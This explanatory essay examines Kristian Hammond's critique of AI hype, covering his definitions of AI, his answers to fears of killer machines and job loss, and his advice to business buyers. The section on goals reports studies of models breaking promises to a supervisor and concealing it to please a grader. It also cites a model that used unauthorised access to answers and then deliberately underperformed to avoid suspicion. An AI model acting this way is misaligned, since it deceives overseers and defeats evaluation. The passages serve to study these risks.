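# Kristian Hammond's critique of AI hype and public misunderstanding of AI

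## Who Kristian Hammond is and how he defined artificial intelligence in 2015

Kristian Hammond is a professor of computer science at Northwestern University who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. In 2010 he co-founded Narrative Science, a company that sold software for turning data into prose, and he had a commercial interest in AI for over a decade. From 2014 he wrote and spoke about AI for business readers. Much of that work attacks hype, meaning hopeful or fearful claims about AI that go beyond the evidence. Hammond believes in machine intelligence and wants more of it, but he objects to how people describe and sell it.

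Hammond studied philosophy as an undergraduate at Yale. He planned to go to law school until an acquaintance from a science-fiction club suggested a programming job, according to Morris (2025), in *Riding the AI Wave*, a profile in Northwestern's magazine. He received a doctorate in computer science from Yale in 1986. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Kristian J. Hammond* lists his adviser as Roger Schank, who built programs meant to understand stories as people do. Hammond then founded the University of Chicago's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He moved to Northwestern in 1998 and set up a centre there for the safety of machine intelligence in 2022.

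Narrative Science worked in natural language generation, the branch of AI that turns data into written sentences. Its product, Quill, wrote readable summaries of figures such as sports statistics or investment holdings. The company began with short game reports for clients such as the website of the Big Ten athletic conference, and later got most of its business from finance and consulting. By February 2016 it had 80 employees and 70 customers, including Credit Suisse and Deloitte, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Northwestern University's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*. Hammond, who later criticized inflated claims about AI, had made at least one himself. In 2011 he forecast that smart software would win a Pulitzer Prize within five years, and he wanted the software to be his, according to the same article. When the five years were nearly up, he still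 thought the prize was a worthy goal, but a more distant one.

Salesforce, the business-software company, bought Narrative Science in late 2021 and merged it into Tableau, its data-visualisation arm. TechTarget's *Tableau completes acquisition of Narrative Science* reports that the parties did not disclose the price. In *Tableau buys Narrative Science* (2021), Ehud Reiter, a language-generation researcher with ties to the rival firm Arria, ranked the company among the leaders in the field and thanked it for promoting the technology to businesses. He also said that in ten years he had never met anyone who worked there, and that he had learned little about how the software worked from its website, which was mostly marketing material.

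### The column of April 2015

Hammond's first column for Computerworld, a trade publication for people who buy and manage corporate computing, appeared on 10 April 2015 under the title *What is artificial intelligence?* A sister site, CIO, carries the same text. The column opens by listing what people were then talking about. Some were arguing over the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Others, most famously Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, were warning of hyper-intelligent machines, and still others were warning that robots would take everyone's job. Real products had also arrived: IBM's question-answering system Watson, Google's work in deep learning, and the talking assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. People also disagreed about whether anyone could build a truly intelligent system at all. Hammond called all this "a lot of noise"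 and proposed to get past it by defining AI.

Hammond defined AI as a part of computer science whose goal is to get computers to do things that people normally do, particularly things we associate with acting intelligently. He wrote that any program therefore counts as AI if it does something we would think intelligent in a human. How the program does it makes no difference, because "it doesn't have to be smart like us."

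Hammond sorted the people who build such programs into camps by how they approach human reasoning. Those who pursue strong AI want to simulate it, so that a success would also explain how humans think, though he said nobody had yet produced a real example. Those who pursue weak AI want systems that work, by any means, and their results don't explain human thought. A middle camp builds systems that borrow from human reasoning without trying to copy it, and Hammond thought most of the powerful work of the day was happening there.

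He then distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as recommending things to a customer or recognising images, while general AI can reason across many kinds. Hammond attributed much of the noise about AI to people mistaking a result in one area for progress across all of intelligent behaviour. For example, he said he would not want a program that is brilliant at finding the nearest petrol station to handle his medical diagnosis.

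Hammond placed each of his examples on only one of the two scales. Applying his criteria to the other scale fills in the rest:

| Example | Relation to human thought | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | Weak (Hammond's placing) | Narrow |
| Watson | In between (Hammond's placing) | Narrow |
| Deep learning | In between (Hammond's placing) | A technique; the image and speech recognisers built with it are narrow |
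| Petrol-station finder | Weak | Narrow (Hammond's placing) |

Every example Hammond named is narrow rather than strong AI, which supports his diagnosis, at least for 2015. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* makes the same case by pointing out that skill at one task doesn't transfer to another. Neither Deep Blue nor Watson can play the board game Go, and AlphaGo, which mastered Go, can't play chess even at a basic level. Hammond cited no one who had made the error, though, so his column doesn't show how common it was.

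The line between weak and in-between AI is less clear than Hammond made it look. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not play like a person. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by its builders, reports that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of that match. It scored positions on more than 8,000 features. But many of those features, such as king safety and pawn structure, are concepts from human chess, and a grandmaster advised the team. The team also designed the search to follow some lines much further than others, partly because they knew that strong human players calculate well past the depth a uniform search can reach. Hammond described the middle camp as using human reasoning only as a guide, so Deep Blue arguably belongs in it.

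### Strong and weak before Hammond, and since

Hammond's definitions of "strong" and "weak" AI differ from the classic ones, which the philosopher John Searle gave in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle defined weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more exactly. He defined strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program really is a mind. On this view, the machine literally understands, and its program explains how people understand.

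Hammond, like Searle, requires a strong AI system to simulate human thinking and so explain it, but he doesn't address whether the machine has a mind. His definition of "weak AI" differs more from Searle's. Searle used the term for work whose whole purpose is to learn about the mind, while Hammond uses it for work that teaches us nothing about the mind. Deep Blue, Hammond's example of weak AI, fits neither of Searle's categories unless somebody uses it to study how people think.

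Hammond's and Searle's definitions can classify the same program differently, as one of Schank's programs shows. Given a story in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and leaves angrily without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions eating. It used a stored representation of what normally happens in restaurants. The program is strong AI under Hammond's definition because it was meant to simulate human understanding. Under Searle's, the answer depends on what its builders claim. If they offer the program only as a way to test a theory of how people read, it is weak AI, which Searle did not object to.

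Searle objected to the larger claims and used Schank's work as his test case. He imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching one set of symbols to another. He gets so good at following the rules that his written answers pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He also saw no reason to suppose that a program explains what he does when he reads English. Some researchers replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese.

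The argument does not affect Hammond's basic definition, which requires only intelligent behaviour, because the man in the room does behave intelligently. It does challenge his account of strong AI. Hammond assumed that a real simulation of human reasoning would explain human reasoning, and Searle denied this. Hammond never mentions the dispute in his column, although Searle had directed the argument at Hammond's own doctoral adviser.

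Usage has since shifted again. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, uses "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and "strong AI" as another name for general AI, and adds consciousness and emotions to the strong kind. This merges two distinctions that Hammond more usefully kept separate. Schank's restaurant program was strong in its aims but very narrow. A machine that could reason about anything, by methods quite unlike ours, would be weak and general, a combination the merged terms can't describe. Rehak also firmly classes large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, as narrow AI. They fit that category poorly by Hammond's test, because a single model can translate a letter, write software and answer a medical question without having been built specifically for any of those jobs.

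### How much the definition lets in

John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, defined AI by behaviour long before Hammond did. In 1955 he described its task as getting a machine to act in a way that people would call intelligent in a human, a definition quoted in Oxford University Press's *What is artificial intelligence?*. Hammond made a small error when he wrote that McCarthy, "a Stanford researcher", coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 during the Dartmouth Conference. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the funding request for that meeting by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, already contains the phrase and is dated 31 August 1955. McCarthy was then teaching mathematics at Dartmouth.

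Hammond's definition is too broad. Oxford University Press notes that before the Second World War a "calculator" was a skilled professional. We also take quick, accurate sums as a sign of intelligence in a schoolchild. A one-dollar pocket calculator outperforms both, so it seems to count as AI under Hammond's definition. The same article describes a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses by looking up each move in a table of all 255,168 possible games. Most people would not call that program AI, but they would feel differently about one that watched people play and worked out for itself when to block. Both programs could make identical moves, so people must be judging them by how they choose those moves, which Hammond had excluded from his definition.

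A broad definition of AI is convenient for companies that sell software. The technology writer Om Malik complained in a New Yorker column (2016) that marketers had "hijacked" the term, and that much of what people called AI was really data analytics, or business as usual. Hammond's definition gives a buyer no grounds for disputing those marketers' use of the term, because if an analyst who spots a trend in the sales figures is using intelligence, then a program that spots it is AI.

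Hammond's company, Narrative Science, sold written accounts of numerical data. He told The New York Times that the company at first avoided the AI label because AI "was still in disrepute." By 2016, according to a passage from the newspaper reproduced by Northwestern University, a start-up with some claim to the label was more likely to attract attention and funding. This shows that use of the label followed the market, but not that Hammond chose his definition to suit his business, and McCarthy's wording is decades older than the company. Because an expert like Reiter could not find out how the software worked, outsiders could judge it only by its output, which is also the only basis for a behavioural definition of AI.

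There is still a good case for a wide definition of AI, and the best statement of it is *Defining AI* (2016), by a panel of researchers convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel argued that a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind, so both belong on one spectrum along with thermostats and Go programs. It also described what people in the field call the AI effect, in which people stop calling a technology AI once it works and everyone is used to it. A stricter definition would therefore have to be rewritten every few years. Malik's column ends with the writer Kevin Kelly's remark that what we can do now would have been AI fifty years ago, which supports a wide definition more than it supports Malik's view.

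I find the panel's defence persuasive for a field of research, which loses little by having vague borders.

Hammond's definition is less useful to a business reader deciding what to buy. If everything from a thermostat upwards has some intelligence, asking whether a product is AI doesn't help much, and the buyer has to ask how much it can do, how independently, and over what range of tasks. Hammond's distinction between narrow and general AI addresses the range of tasks, so it is more useful in the column than the definition.

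Lawmakers, who have to decide which products their rules cover, have defined AI by how it works. The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that amendments adopted in July 2026 did not change that wording. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude a dashboard that merely displays total sales and trends, much as Malik would. They also give the example of a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules and scores positions without learning from data, which may fall outside the definition. The guidelines do not name Deep Blue, but the description is close to it, so Hammond's standard example of weak AI might not count as AI under the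 Act.

Later writers have made complaints like Malik's. Rehak uses "Zeitgeist AI" to mean the habit of calling anything digital AI, and cites a 2022 German report which found that public bodies often described projects as AI-based when they ran on conventional software. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the word from debate wherever possible. They examine military software for logistics, intelligence analysis, target selection and drone swarms, and argue that an objection to one system often fails to apply to another. Hammond had warned readers against generalising from a narrow success, and Wood and his co-authors apply the same caution to narrow failures. They recommend naming the particular system and the job it does.

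## His answer to fears of killer machines and lost jobs, 2014 to 2015

Hammond answered Musk and Hawking several months before he mentioned them in his first column. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on 24 October 2014, while taking questions at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. He compared its developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, summarised him as calling for an international regulatory framework. The longer quotation in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) is more tentative. Musk said he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some oversight, maybe at the national and international level, to make sure "we don't do something very foolish."

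The physicist Stephen Hawking gave his warning in early December, when an interviewer asked about the new software that suggested his next word to help him speak. He thought such simple AI had been very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, he said, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The same article quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversational program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" but said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than us would help, ignore or destroy us.

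Hammond replied two weeks later in an interview with the technology site Dataconomy, *Why AI Isn’t Going to Kill You Or Steal Your Job* (McNulty, 2014). He said that almost everyone thinks a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible until someone mentions killing, and then they are terrified. He thought such a machine was possible but the terror was misplaced. A true AI would need goals, and its builders could simply make "don't kill everybody" one of the higher priorities. He joked that his own company's software, Quill, could only explain someone to death. He called Musk's proposal to regulate immediately "absurdist" because AI of that kind was still only an idea, and he worried more about New York being underwater in 30 years.

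Hammond's joke about Quill doesn't address the fears of Musk or Hawking, who were not worried about software that writes reports. He agreed with them more than his tone suggests about the machines that did worry them. He expected computers to become at least as intelligent as people, "maybe in my lifetime", because he thought people and computers belong to the same world of cause and effect. He disagreed with them about how hard such machines would be to control and when anyone should start trying.

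In a television interview for NBC Bay Area's *Chances of a Robotic Takeover Pretty Slim Says Computer Scientist*, Hammond compared fearing AI to fearing that your children will grow up smarter than you and turn on you. He said the odds are slim, because you tell them not to and also give them an environment where it would be very hard. This second safeguard is a better answer than the one about goals, because it allows for a machine that doesn't do as it is told. It is less clear what environment would contain a machine cleverer than its builders.

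### Choosing a goal and getting a machine to keep it

The strongest objection to Hammond comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argue that it is hard to state a goal that matches what you want. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) Musk had recommended on Twitter that August, imagined a machine told to make people smile that paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Russell often cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat.

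"Don't kill everybody" has the same weakness. A machine could obey it and still kill half of humanity or lock everyone up. Ranking the rule against the machine's other goals doesn't solve the problem either. If the rule is high on the list but not first, a goal above it can override it. If it comes strictly first, any tiny reduction in the chance of extinction outweighs everything else the machine could do, and the machine might never do anything useful.

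Hammond himself jokingly gave a good example of how an AI could fully obey "don't kill everybody" and still change the human species. He said that a third of American marriages resulted from online dating, so algorithms were already shaping whom people had children with. If he were an AI, he said, he would get into the dating systems rather than blow anyone up, and match nice, calm people until the whole species was calm.

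A well-stated goal helps only if it governs what the machine does. Hammond talked as though builders could write goals into a system and rank them. That is a natural assumption for someone who trained on hand-built programs like Schank's, but developers now shape language models largely by training. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended.

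Researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for the second result, which they call reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. They took early and late snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, although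 it needed that tool to finish its coding task.

The share of runs in which the model broke its promise appears in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026):

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. In one transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late model wrote that leadership treats any lie as a failure. It then reasoned about how its work would be graded, wrote "This is explicit deception", and broke the promise without telling the supervisor.

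This result counts against Hammond's claim that setting the priorities is enough, because the model could state what its developers wanted and still act against it. But the 9% figure gives him some support, since the same model mostly kept its word when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Builders who reward the right behaviour may well get it, at least while the model expects to be graded. Højmark and colleagues warn that such good behaviour may not last when nobody is grading, and that the problem is hard to train away, because punishing a lie may only teach the model where lies get punished.

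The experiment is limited because the snapshots are not the o3 that OpenAI released and the beliefs were artificial. The researchers also checked their method on models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the company's leadership. The method identified the right party every time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

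### Whether the constraints could wait

Hammond left open whether constraints would be needed, but said that the time to consider them was when something like a complete AI came closer. There is a reasonable case for waiting. Nobody could have run the o3 experiment in 2014, because no such model existed, and rules written for an imaginary machine may not suit the real one.

There may be little time between "close" and "too late". The machine Hawking described would improve itself at an increasing rate. Russell told the World Economic Forum that once a machine reaches human level at a task, going further is not that hard, because machines have large advantages in speed, bandwidth and memory. Research can also start before the machines exist. Højmark and colleagues trace one version of the behavior they measured, in which a model seeks its grader's approval to protect some other aim, to work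 published in 2019, well before o3.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long regulation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, more than five years later. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations.

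The gap in the draft partly supports Hammond, because if officials in 2021 did not foresee which systems would matter most, officials in 2014 would have done worse. But the delay counts against him, because a government that waits until dangerous systems are visibly near, and then takes five years to act, will probably be late. He also replied to a stronger proposal than Musk's. Oversight can take the form of testing and inspection, which require much less foresight about how a machine will work than detailed design rules do.

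"Absurdist" was an overstatement in 2014 and would be wrong now. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Work, jobs and "magic"

In the December 2014 interview, Hammond said AI would take over work, not jobs. He said systems like Watson and Quill were doing tasks that people did not much enjoy. An analyst who no longer had to write routine reports could explore the data and find something new. He described the machine as a partner whose job is to make us smarter.

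A job is made up of tasks, so the distinction makes sense, but it settles less than Hammond implied. Suppose ten analysts each spend half their time on reports, and software takes over all the reports. The employer can keep all ten and get twice as much analysis, or keep five and get the same amount as before. The choice depends on how much analysis the employer wants, which we can't infer from the software's ability to write reports.

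Ten months later Hammond was much harder on this kind of comfort. In his Computerworld column of 26 October 2015, Hammond (2015), in *How machines and humans will coexist in the future*, examined three common reassurances:

- Machines destroy jobs but create others. The cotton gin, for example, ended the cleaning of cotton by hand, but production grew so much that the work shifted to picking.
- Machines take only some of the work, and people keep the parts that need creativity, insight or personal communication. In a gentler version, human intuition and machine analysis work as partners.
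- People will always have to design the next generation of machines, as cars created a need for mechanics and automobile designers.

He called the last of these particularly presumptuous because it amounts to technologists saying that machines will do many things but never what technologists do. He granted that all three had merit, but he thought they shared an assumption that machines will always lack something people have, such as intuition, empathy or self-awareness. He saw no reason to believe any of these gaps would last. He wrote that people rarely question the assumption because they prefer a world in which machines cannot be their equals.

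To support this, he cited Margaret Boden, a pioneer of AI and cognitive science, who had remarked that the only alternative to believing that a machine can model human thought is to believe that our minds are the product of "magic". Hammond argued that either we are part of the world of causation or we are not, and if we are, AI is possible.

This choice leaves out Searle's position that brains produce minds through biology rather than magic, but that running a program does not produce a mind. But his view doesn't justify the three reassurances. An employer pays for what a worker does, so a machine that only behaves as if it had empathy could still take a job that calls for it. Boden's point shows only that such machines are possible in principle, not when they will arrive or what they will cost.

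Cost matters because the first reassurance can hold without Hammond's shared assumption. Economists have long argued that people can find work alongside someone who is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving him the typing, because her time is limited. People could keep jobs beside superior machines for the same reason, as long as computing power stays scarce. But their wages might be very low, since few employers would pay a person more than a machine would cost for the same work.

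Hammond's two positions are consistent only if they refer to different periods. If "work, not jobs" describes Watson and Quill in 2014, it is compatible with the later column. But he phrased it as a general forecast, which makes it nearly the same as the second reassurance, that the machine does the dull part and people move up to discovery. In 2015 he said there was no reason to think that only people would continue to make discoveries. He had already undercut the forecast in the 2014 interview where he made it, by predicting machines at least as intelligent as people.

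The 2014 version was also more convenient for Narrative Science, which sold report-writing software to firms full of analysts. Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because he also signed the less comforting column as the company's chief scientist. But he put off the hard question of what happens to us when a machine can do everything we do, and do it better. He called that "an argument for another day" and turned to the need for machines to explain themselves.

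### The evidence on hiring in 2026

The best-known American evidence comes from payroll records covering millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10% in less exposed ones. This left employment in the exposed group about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

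The shortfall comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people use AI more to assist workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and written procedures, and grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

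Hammond's 2014 argument holds up fairly well for people who already had jobs, but much less well for those trying to get one. His example was an analyst who hands over routine reports to software and moves on to better work, but firms also give routine reports to beginners. If software writes them, the analyst may be better off while the firm hires nobody new.

It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work and rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers present the figures as descriptive, not as an estimate of AI's effect.

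French data show a similar fall in hiring without a clear fall in employment. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France study from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer people are leaving their jobs.

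The evidence for AI's role is even weaker in Canada. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Statistics Canada reported that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A newer study by the agency found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, Head Topics reported in November 2026. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding jobs there. But it dates that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared.

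A general slump in youth hiring could explain much of the Canadian decline, but it would not by itself explain the American gap between young workers in exposed occupations and other young workers.

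## His 2015 guide for business buyers

Hammond wrote *Practical Artificial Intelligence for Dummies, Narrative Science Edition* for people deciding whether to buy AI. Narrative Science released it as a free download in July 2015. It was a custom edition, which Wiley, the publisher of the For Dummies series, produces for corporate clients. In its press release, Narrative Science said that companies were unsure how AI fitted their plans or even what it was, and promised an accurate account amid "so much hype, fear and confusion".

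Built In Chicago, a technology news site, quotes Hammond's hope that readers would learn to ask vendors the right questions and not "get bullied by sales pitches" such as "It's very complicated" or "It is an absolutely unique approach." His message in the booklet is that the real danger in AI is knowing too little to judge a system. This danger is smaller than those Musk and Hawking described, but managers can reduce it.

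### Why AI had come back

Buyers in 2015 had good reason to doubt AI, because it had disappointed people before. Hammond addressed this in his September 2015 Computerworld column, *Why artificial intelligence is succeeding*. He argued that the core techniques had not changed drastically, but that older systems had fallen short because they lacked computing power, data and speed, all of which were now available. The booklet similarly lists data, scale and processing power as what had changed in AI's favour.

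If he was right, a buyer should be suspicious of a vendor who boasts about a unique algorithm, and should ask about the data instead.

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, describes decades in which AI impressed people on toy problems in the laboratory but failed to scale up for practical use. Weak computers were only one cause. Another was that the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s relied on rules and logic that people wrote by hand, and made no use of statistics. A faster computer would have run those rules faster but would not have supplied the rules that were missing. The move to systems that learn from data was a large change in technique.

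Hammond's case is stronger if "the techniques of yesteryear" include ideas that were known but out of favour. Neural networks go back to the 1950s, and the standard way of training them was well known by the late 1980s. In 2012 a network of an established type won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, after its builders used graphics chips to train it on more than a million labelled photographs. This closely fits his account of old methods combined with new resources.

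Two years after the column, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The leading language networks before it processed text one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer compares all the words in a passage at once and learns which are relevant to each other. Developers can split that work across thousands of chips, so they can train on far more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text fell predictably as they increased its size, training data and computing power.

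Hammond was therefore right about where the gains would come from, and he said so before most business readers had heard of deep learning. But he mistakenly treated design as more or less settled. Scale helped as much as it did because someone invented a design that could use it.

### How Watson adds up evidence

In the booklet, Hammond divides the work of an AI system into sensing, reasoning and acting. Sensing means taking in speech, images, text or figures, reasoning means working out what they mean, and acting means using the result, for instance to answer a question or write a report. The division is useful to a buyer because a product can be good at one part and bad at another. For example, a voice assistant may transcribe a question perfectly and still get the answer wrong.

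He explains reasoning most clearly in the September column, where he describes Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson first analyses the question to find its elements and how they relate. It then builds thousands of patterns from the question's words and looks for matches in a huge body of text. Each match counts as evidence for an answer, and Watson scores each answer by its total evidence.

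Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch*. Some texts contain "*Middlemarch*, by George Eliot", others "Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*", and every match adds to Eliot's score. A stray page naming Dickens as the author adds a little to his. Hammond concluded that more text makes the right answer more likely to score highest and faulty information less likely to interfere.

That holds only if the mistakes are independent. If a hundred websites copy the page about Dickens, Watson finds a hundred matches where there is one piece of evidence, and more text makes the problem worse.

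The same weakness affects Naive Bayes, a simple method for combining clues that Hammond describes in the booklet. It starts with the odds that something is true before anyone looks at the clues, then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is how many times more often the clue turns up when the thing is true than when it is false. The numbers below are invented for illustration. A company wants to know whether an invoice is fraudulent, and the group it is checking has one fraudulent invoice for every ten honest ones.

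| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.1 to 1 |
| The supplier's bank account is new | 4 | 0.4 to 1 |
| The supplier has no order history | 6 | 2.4 to 1 |
| The supplier's address is new to the company's records | 5 | 12 to 1 |

Odds of 12 to 1 equal a probability of 12/13, or about 92%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each clue has a weight and the system adds up the weights, much as Watson totals its matches.

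The method is "naive" because it assumes that the clues are independent once you know whether the invoice is fraudulent. These three aren't, because any new supplier has a new bank account, no order history and an unfamiliar address. If all three clues are one signal that the supplier is new, with a ratio of 6, the odds of fraud are 0.6 to 1. That is a probability of about 38%, so the invoice is probably legitimate.

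How much this matters depends on what the company does with the score. If it only uses scores to choose which invoices a clerk checks first, an inflated figure wastes some of the clerk's time. If it automatically blocks every payment that scores above 90%, it will refuse to pay many honest new suppliers.

A buyer can catch the error without following the mathematics by asking the vendor how many of the past cases that the system scored at around 90% were actually fraud. If only four in ten were, the system is counting something more than once or has some other fault. The buyer can also ask which clues tend to appear together, and ask to see the test repeated on the company's own invoices.

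### What became of Watson

Hammond called Watson "an exceptional system", though he saw little new AI technology in it. According to Fortune (2017), some large companies privately noted that Watson was a set of technologies they would have to put together on site. They also had to prepare their data for it, so buying Watson was more like starting a big integration project than buying a product.

The best-known failure was in medicine. In 2013, MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, set out to have Watson diagnose certain cancers and recommend treatments. *Artificial Intelligence for the Real World* (Davenport and Ronanki, 2018) reports that the centre put the project on hold in 2017, after spending more than $62 million, and had never used the system on patients. Meanwhile, the centre's IT group was trying AI on less ambitious tasks, such as recommending hotels to patients' families. Davenport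 and Ronanki advise other companies not to start with "moon shots".

Hammond's column suggests one reason for the trouble, although there may have been others. He warned that when Watson has only a few documents, it is unlikely to find what it needs in a form it can process. Thousands of texts state who wrote *Middlemarch*, but far fewer describe how to treat a patient with a particular tumour and medical history, and the doctors who write about such cases may disagree.

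In 2022 IBM sold much of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. A year later IBM revived the name as watsonx, a set of tools for building with newer kinds of model. Hammond had described Watson's method of reasoning correctly, but his description gave hospitals very little help in deciding whether to buy Watson.

### The ten tips, and whether broad means shallow

Hammond condensed his advice into ten tips for judging AI products, and the trade magazine eWeek drew on the booklet for a slide show in February 2017, according to Northwestern University's *Hammond's Artificial Intelligence Tips Featured in eWeek*.

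One tip refers to the emperor's new clothes, the story in which courtiers praise cloth they cannot see because they are afraid of looking stupid. A manager who nods along to "It's very complicated" is in much the same position. The tip is useful when a vendor is making something simple sound complicated. It helps less when nobody fully understands the system, as with today's language models. A vendor can also clearly and confidently explain a product that doesn't work, so the buyer also needs to see results.

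The sixth tip is the most dated. Hammond told buyers that the more subjects a system covers, the more shallowly it will cover each one. This follows from his distinction between narrow and general AI, and buyers in 2015 also had a practical reason to believe it. O'Reilly's *What is artificial intelligence?* describes Watson as a question-and-answer machine that people had to tune for each subject. If tuning for each subject costs money, a vendor who covers twenty subjects on a fixed budget will cover each less well than a vendor who spends the same budget on two.

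Language models broke that link between breadth and cost, because developers train one model on text about nearly everything. The evaluation organisation METR measures the depth of such models by their "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. It was about one hour in March 2025. Although the models are general-purpose, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

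General models are still much better at some things than others. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article, which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, gives reinforcement learning as the likely cause. This method works well where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show. So a general model can be strong in one area and weak in another for reasons largely unrelated to how many areas it covers.

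Robotics is a harder test of the tip, because companies have spent years building specialised controllers for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scenes, which is impressive for a language model but not nearly good enough for a warehouse.

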